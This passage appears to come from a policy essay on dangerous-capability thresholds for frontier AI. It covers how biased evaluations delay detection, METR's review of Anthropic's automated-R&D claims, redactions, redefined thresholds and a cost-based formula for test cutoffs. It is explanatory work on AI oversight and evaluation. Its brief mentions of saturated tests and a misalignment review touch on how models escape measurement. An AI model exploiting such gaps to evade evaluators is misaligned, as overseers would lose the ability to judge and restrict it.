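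For a measure that grows by doubling, such as the time horizon, the delay can be given in months:

delay = doubling time × log₂(true ability / estimated ability).

If ability doubles every 3.6 months and a developer's estimate is half the true value, the developer notices the crossing 3.6 months late. AISI's old token limit led to estimates of the leading models' hacking horizon that were a seventh of the true value. At the same pace, an error that large would delay the developer by about 10 months in noticing the crossing.

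Faster progress shortens the delay in months, but the model's capability is still twice the threshold when the developer notices. Safeguards also take as long to build as before. If they take six months, ability will triple in that time.

### Deciding without a test that works

By 2026, many tests had become too easy for the leading developers' models. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk that Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, would cause a catastrophe by automating research. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the argument relied substantially on evidence that outsiders couldn't see: internal test suites, monitoring for signs of acceleration, and a survey of staff who used the model.

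METR (2026) found the survey weak because the sample was small, the answer options were coarse, and earlier METR research had shown that people judge such questions badly. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR objected to the reasoning too, because AI could speed up research a great deal before it automated the work completely. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on the report's evidence alone. It accepted the conclusion because of its own tests of Opus 4.6 and because nobody had reported the model automating a key field in the months after its release.

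Surveys can also suggest that a model is more useful than it is. Anthropic's staff reported that Claude Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* takes this to mean that the model was as useful as letting every employee get four hours of work done every hour, including in meetings. Redwood Research thought this very unlikely.

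By August, Anthropic's clearest evaluations had saturated and no longer registered gains, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The company's threshold for AI research was doubling the pace of progress. SiliconANGLE reported that Anthropic judged it had not reached this threshold but was less confident than before. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) adds that the company had no plans to release its strongest internal model but was not slowing development broadly. Withholding a model from the public does little to reduce this danger, since the speed-up comes from the company's own researchers using it.

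Anthropic also changed its threshold for novel weapons from AI that could "significantly help" people trying to build them to AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. Anthropic wrote that its models may give significant help but do not meet the new threshold. The same evidence would have come much closer to meeting the old one. The new wording is better because it is more specific, but a developer that redefines a threshold as its models approach it should also publish its verdict under the old definition.

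When a test can't settle the question, developers can also apply the safeguards anyway. Anthropic did this in 2025 with Claude Opus 4, which it thought might have dangerous biological capabilities. OpenAI did the same in August 2026 when it restricted work on Astra. Both companies responded to uncertainty with more caution, whereas the February risk report gave a verdict of very low risk based on weak evidence.

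### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR conducted the most detailed outside review of a threshold decision so far, which took 11 weeks, from August to October 2026. Anthropic gave METR data on computing power and staffing, and internal benchmark scores, including those of unreleased models. METR also interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees but did not try the unreleased models itself.

Most of METR's team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. The public part of the evidence is Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index:

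| Analysis | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 times (confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other assumptions about task difficulty | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from other companies included | 1.4 times |

The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. METR thought most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well, so the real uncertainty is larger. Anthropic had also progressed rather slowly just before late 2025, which may make the later speed-up look bigger.

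*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's tentative view that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October, while other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

Outsiders can check little of this because of Anthropic's redactions. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence was open to several interpretations. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to verify, but defended them by saying the details could show other companies how to go faster. That may well be true, but readers still have to rely on METR's judgment.

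In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might plausibly have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. In August Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa writes that the private version gave a central estimate just below two, and that Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low but considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

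The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than any plausible measurement error. If the interval of 1.5 to 2.8 in METR's later analysis is a 95% interval, there was about a 40% chance that the true factor exceeded two, which the phrase "not yet" doesn't convey. Under the cost rule, a developer should then treat the threshold as crossed if a miss is more than 1.5 times as bad as a false alarm.

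#### Twelve times as productive, twice as fast

In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said their best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Individual speed and the company's progress are different quantities, and *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) estimates how they might be related. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment.

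Progress in AI comes from better methods and from more computing power. If the two contributed equally before and computing power keeps growing at its old rate, better methods have to arrive three times as fast for total progress to double, since (1 + 3) / 2 = 2. If methods contributed two-thirds, the required factor is 2.5. Researchers also need computing power for their experiments. In a simple model where labour and experiments matter equally,

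pace of new methods ∝ √(labour × computing power for experiments).

With the same computing power, tripling the pace therefore takes nine times the labour. Cotra uses a range of 4 to 9 to allow for uncertainty, then raises the estimate to about 10 because the easiest ideas are found first.

That is close to the staff's 12, but the match could be a coincidence, because the model is flexible and the staff's figure comes from an emoji poll. The calculation is more useful for showing that individuals can speed up a lot while the company speeds up only modestly. In the equal-shares version, even a real fourfold gain from Mythos would have raised total progress by only half.

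#### Whether Anthropic had met the threshold

As Cotra summarises it, Anthropic's policy counts the threshold as met when the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is the plausible cause. Early in November, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, writing the day after METR published, thought Anthropic had already met it.

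The answer depends partly on whether the policy's second condition requires AI to account for the whole doubling or only to be its main cause. If progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone has raised the pace to 1.8 times the old one, which meets the condition only under the second reading.

On 10 November Anthropic amended the filing and stated that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

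A threshold that includes expected progress can remove the delay of waiting for proof. If a developer's estimates run 3.6 months late, a reliable forecast of the next four months makes up for the delay. But Barnett and Thiergart doubt that evaluations can forecast capabilities reliably, and a forecast is even harder for outsiders to check than a test score. Here the forecast was a reason to restrict the company, so there is little reason to suspect it was self-serving. A forecast that a model would stay below a threshold would deserve more suspicion.

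Developers had published earlier estimates in their system cards, the documents that accompany a new model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic gave a speed-up of at least 1.5 in the card for Opus 5.5 and about 1.7 in a later card for Haiku. METR reached 1.9 after adding recent internal models. Someone who saw only the released models could still argue that the pace had jumped once, with Mythos, and then returned to normal.

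### Do published results support the conclusions?

In 2025 Zach Stein-Perlman argued in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* that developers published high scores and declared their models safe without explaining how the scores supported that conclusion. OpenAI's o3 matched or beat experts on three biology tests and did well on a fourth that was nearly saturated. OpenAI concluded that o3 was on the verge of giving novices meaningful help but not yet there, and did not say what result would have changed that conclusion. Google DeepMind reported Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores on six multiple-choice tests without comparing them with human scores.

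Anthropic's reports had a different gap. The company wrote that one biology test had become so easy that it could no longer rule out danger in Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When it released the Claude 4 models, it reported results from the same test without repeating the warning.

A reader replied that a very high bar may be reasonable because the tests don't require long-term memory or learning on the job, so a model can beat experts on them and still be of limited use to someone carrying out a real project. The argument is fair, but a developer who believes it should say so and state what score would count as dangerous. The same reader could not see why Anthropic thought Opus 4 might be dangerous but Sonnet 4 was not.

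Some of this has improved. Anthropic now publishes long risk reports and lets METR criticise them, and METR expected the company to revise the February report in response to its review. The terms of access have also improved. Anthropic could veto publication of *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) or redact any part of it, although it made no redactions. In the November assessment, Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose that it had done so and whether this affected the findings.

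The original complaint still partly applies. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, finds that Anthropic concedes several objections in the August report but leaves its conclusions unchanged. Outside review is also still voluntary. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, gained the power to demand an audit of these reports, but The Next Web found that the trust had not used it.

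### Deriving a cutoff from costs

A developer who published its cutoff and the reasons for it would answer much of this criticism. The reasons can come from the costs of the two errors. If M is the cost of a miss, F the cost of a false alarm and p the probability that the model is above the threshold, the cost rule comes down to flagging the model when

p > F / (F + M) = 1 / (1 + R),

where R = M / F, the number of times worse a miss is.

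To turn this into a score, the tester needs to know how p depends on the score. Suppose the error follows a bell curve with standard error s, and that no level of ability near the threshold seemed more likely than another before the test. Then

cutoff = threshold − z × s,

where z is the point on a standard bell curve that has a share R / (1 + R) of the curve below it. For a developer worried about any model that can solve 60% of a certain kind of hacking task, this gives:

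| R | Flag when p exceeds | z | Cutoff with 40 tasks | Cutoff with 160 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0 | 60% | 60% |
| 9 | 10% | 1.28 | 50% | 55% |
| 99 | 1% | 2.33 | 42% | 51% |
| 999 | 0.1% | 3.09 | 36% | 48% |

Each tenfold increase in R lowers the cutoff by less than the previous one, so a developer can choose a sensible cutoff without knowing R precisely. A more precise test brings the cutoff closer to the threshold, so fewer harmless models score above it. If R is 99, a model that can really solve 45% of the tasks will probably score above the cutoff on the shorter test and below it on the longer one.

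Any bias needs a separate correction. Suppose the threshold is a time horizon of 100 hours, the standard error is one doubling, and R is 99. The cutoff is then 2.33 doublings below the threshold, at 20 hours. If the measured horizon also tends to be only half the true one, the cutoff should be 10 hours. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, the developer will flag a model about eight months before the true horizon is likely to reach 100 hours.

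### The case against a very low cutoff

Eight months of restrictions can themselves do harm. The skills that let a model attack a network also help the people who defend it, and strict biology filters get in the way of medical research. These losses are part of F, and a developer who leaves them out will set the cutoff too low. F is also larger if a careful company stops while less careful ones continue.

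A very low cutoff can also make the test pointless. If every new model exceeds it, dangerous and harmless models get the same result, so by Bayes' theorem the flag doesn't change the probability that a model is dangerous. A developer may still have good reason to apply safeguards to every model, but then it doesn't need the test to decide when to apply them.

Repeated false alarms also make it easier for staff to explain away the next warning. Bova and colleagues list motivated reasoning among the barriers to good testing, in which staff on a tight deadline dismiss early warnings as false positives and put their effort into justifying the dismissal.

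These objections are strongest when a flag triggers a single response with a large F. F is small for another week of testing, larger for stricter security and very large for halting development, so each response should have its own cutoff. A developer could reasonably order more tests at a 0.1% chance of danger, tighten access to the model at 1%, and halt development at 10%. OpenAI's handling of Astra was similar in form, with restrictions imposed 25 days before the verdict on the Critical threshold.
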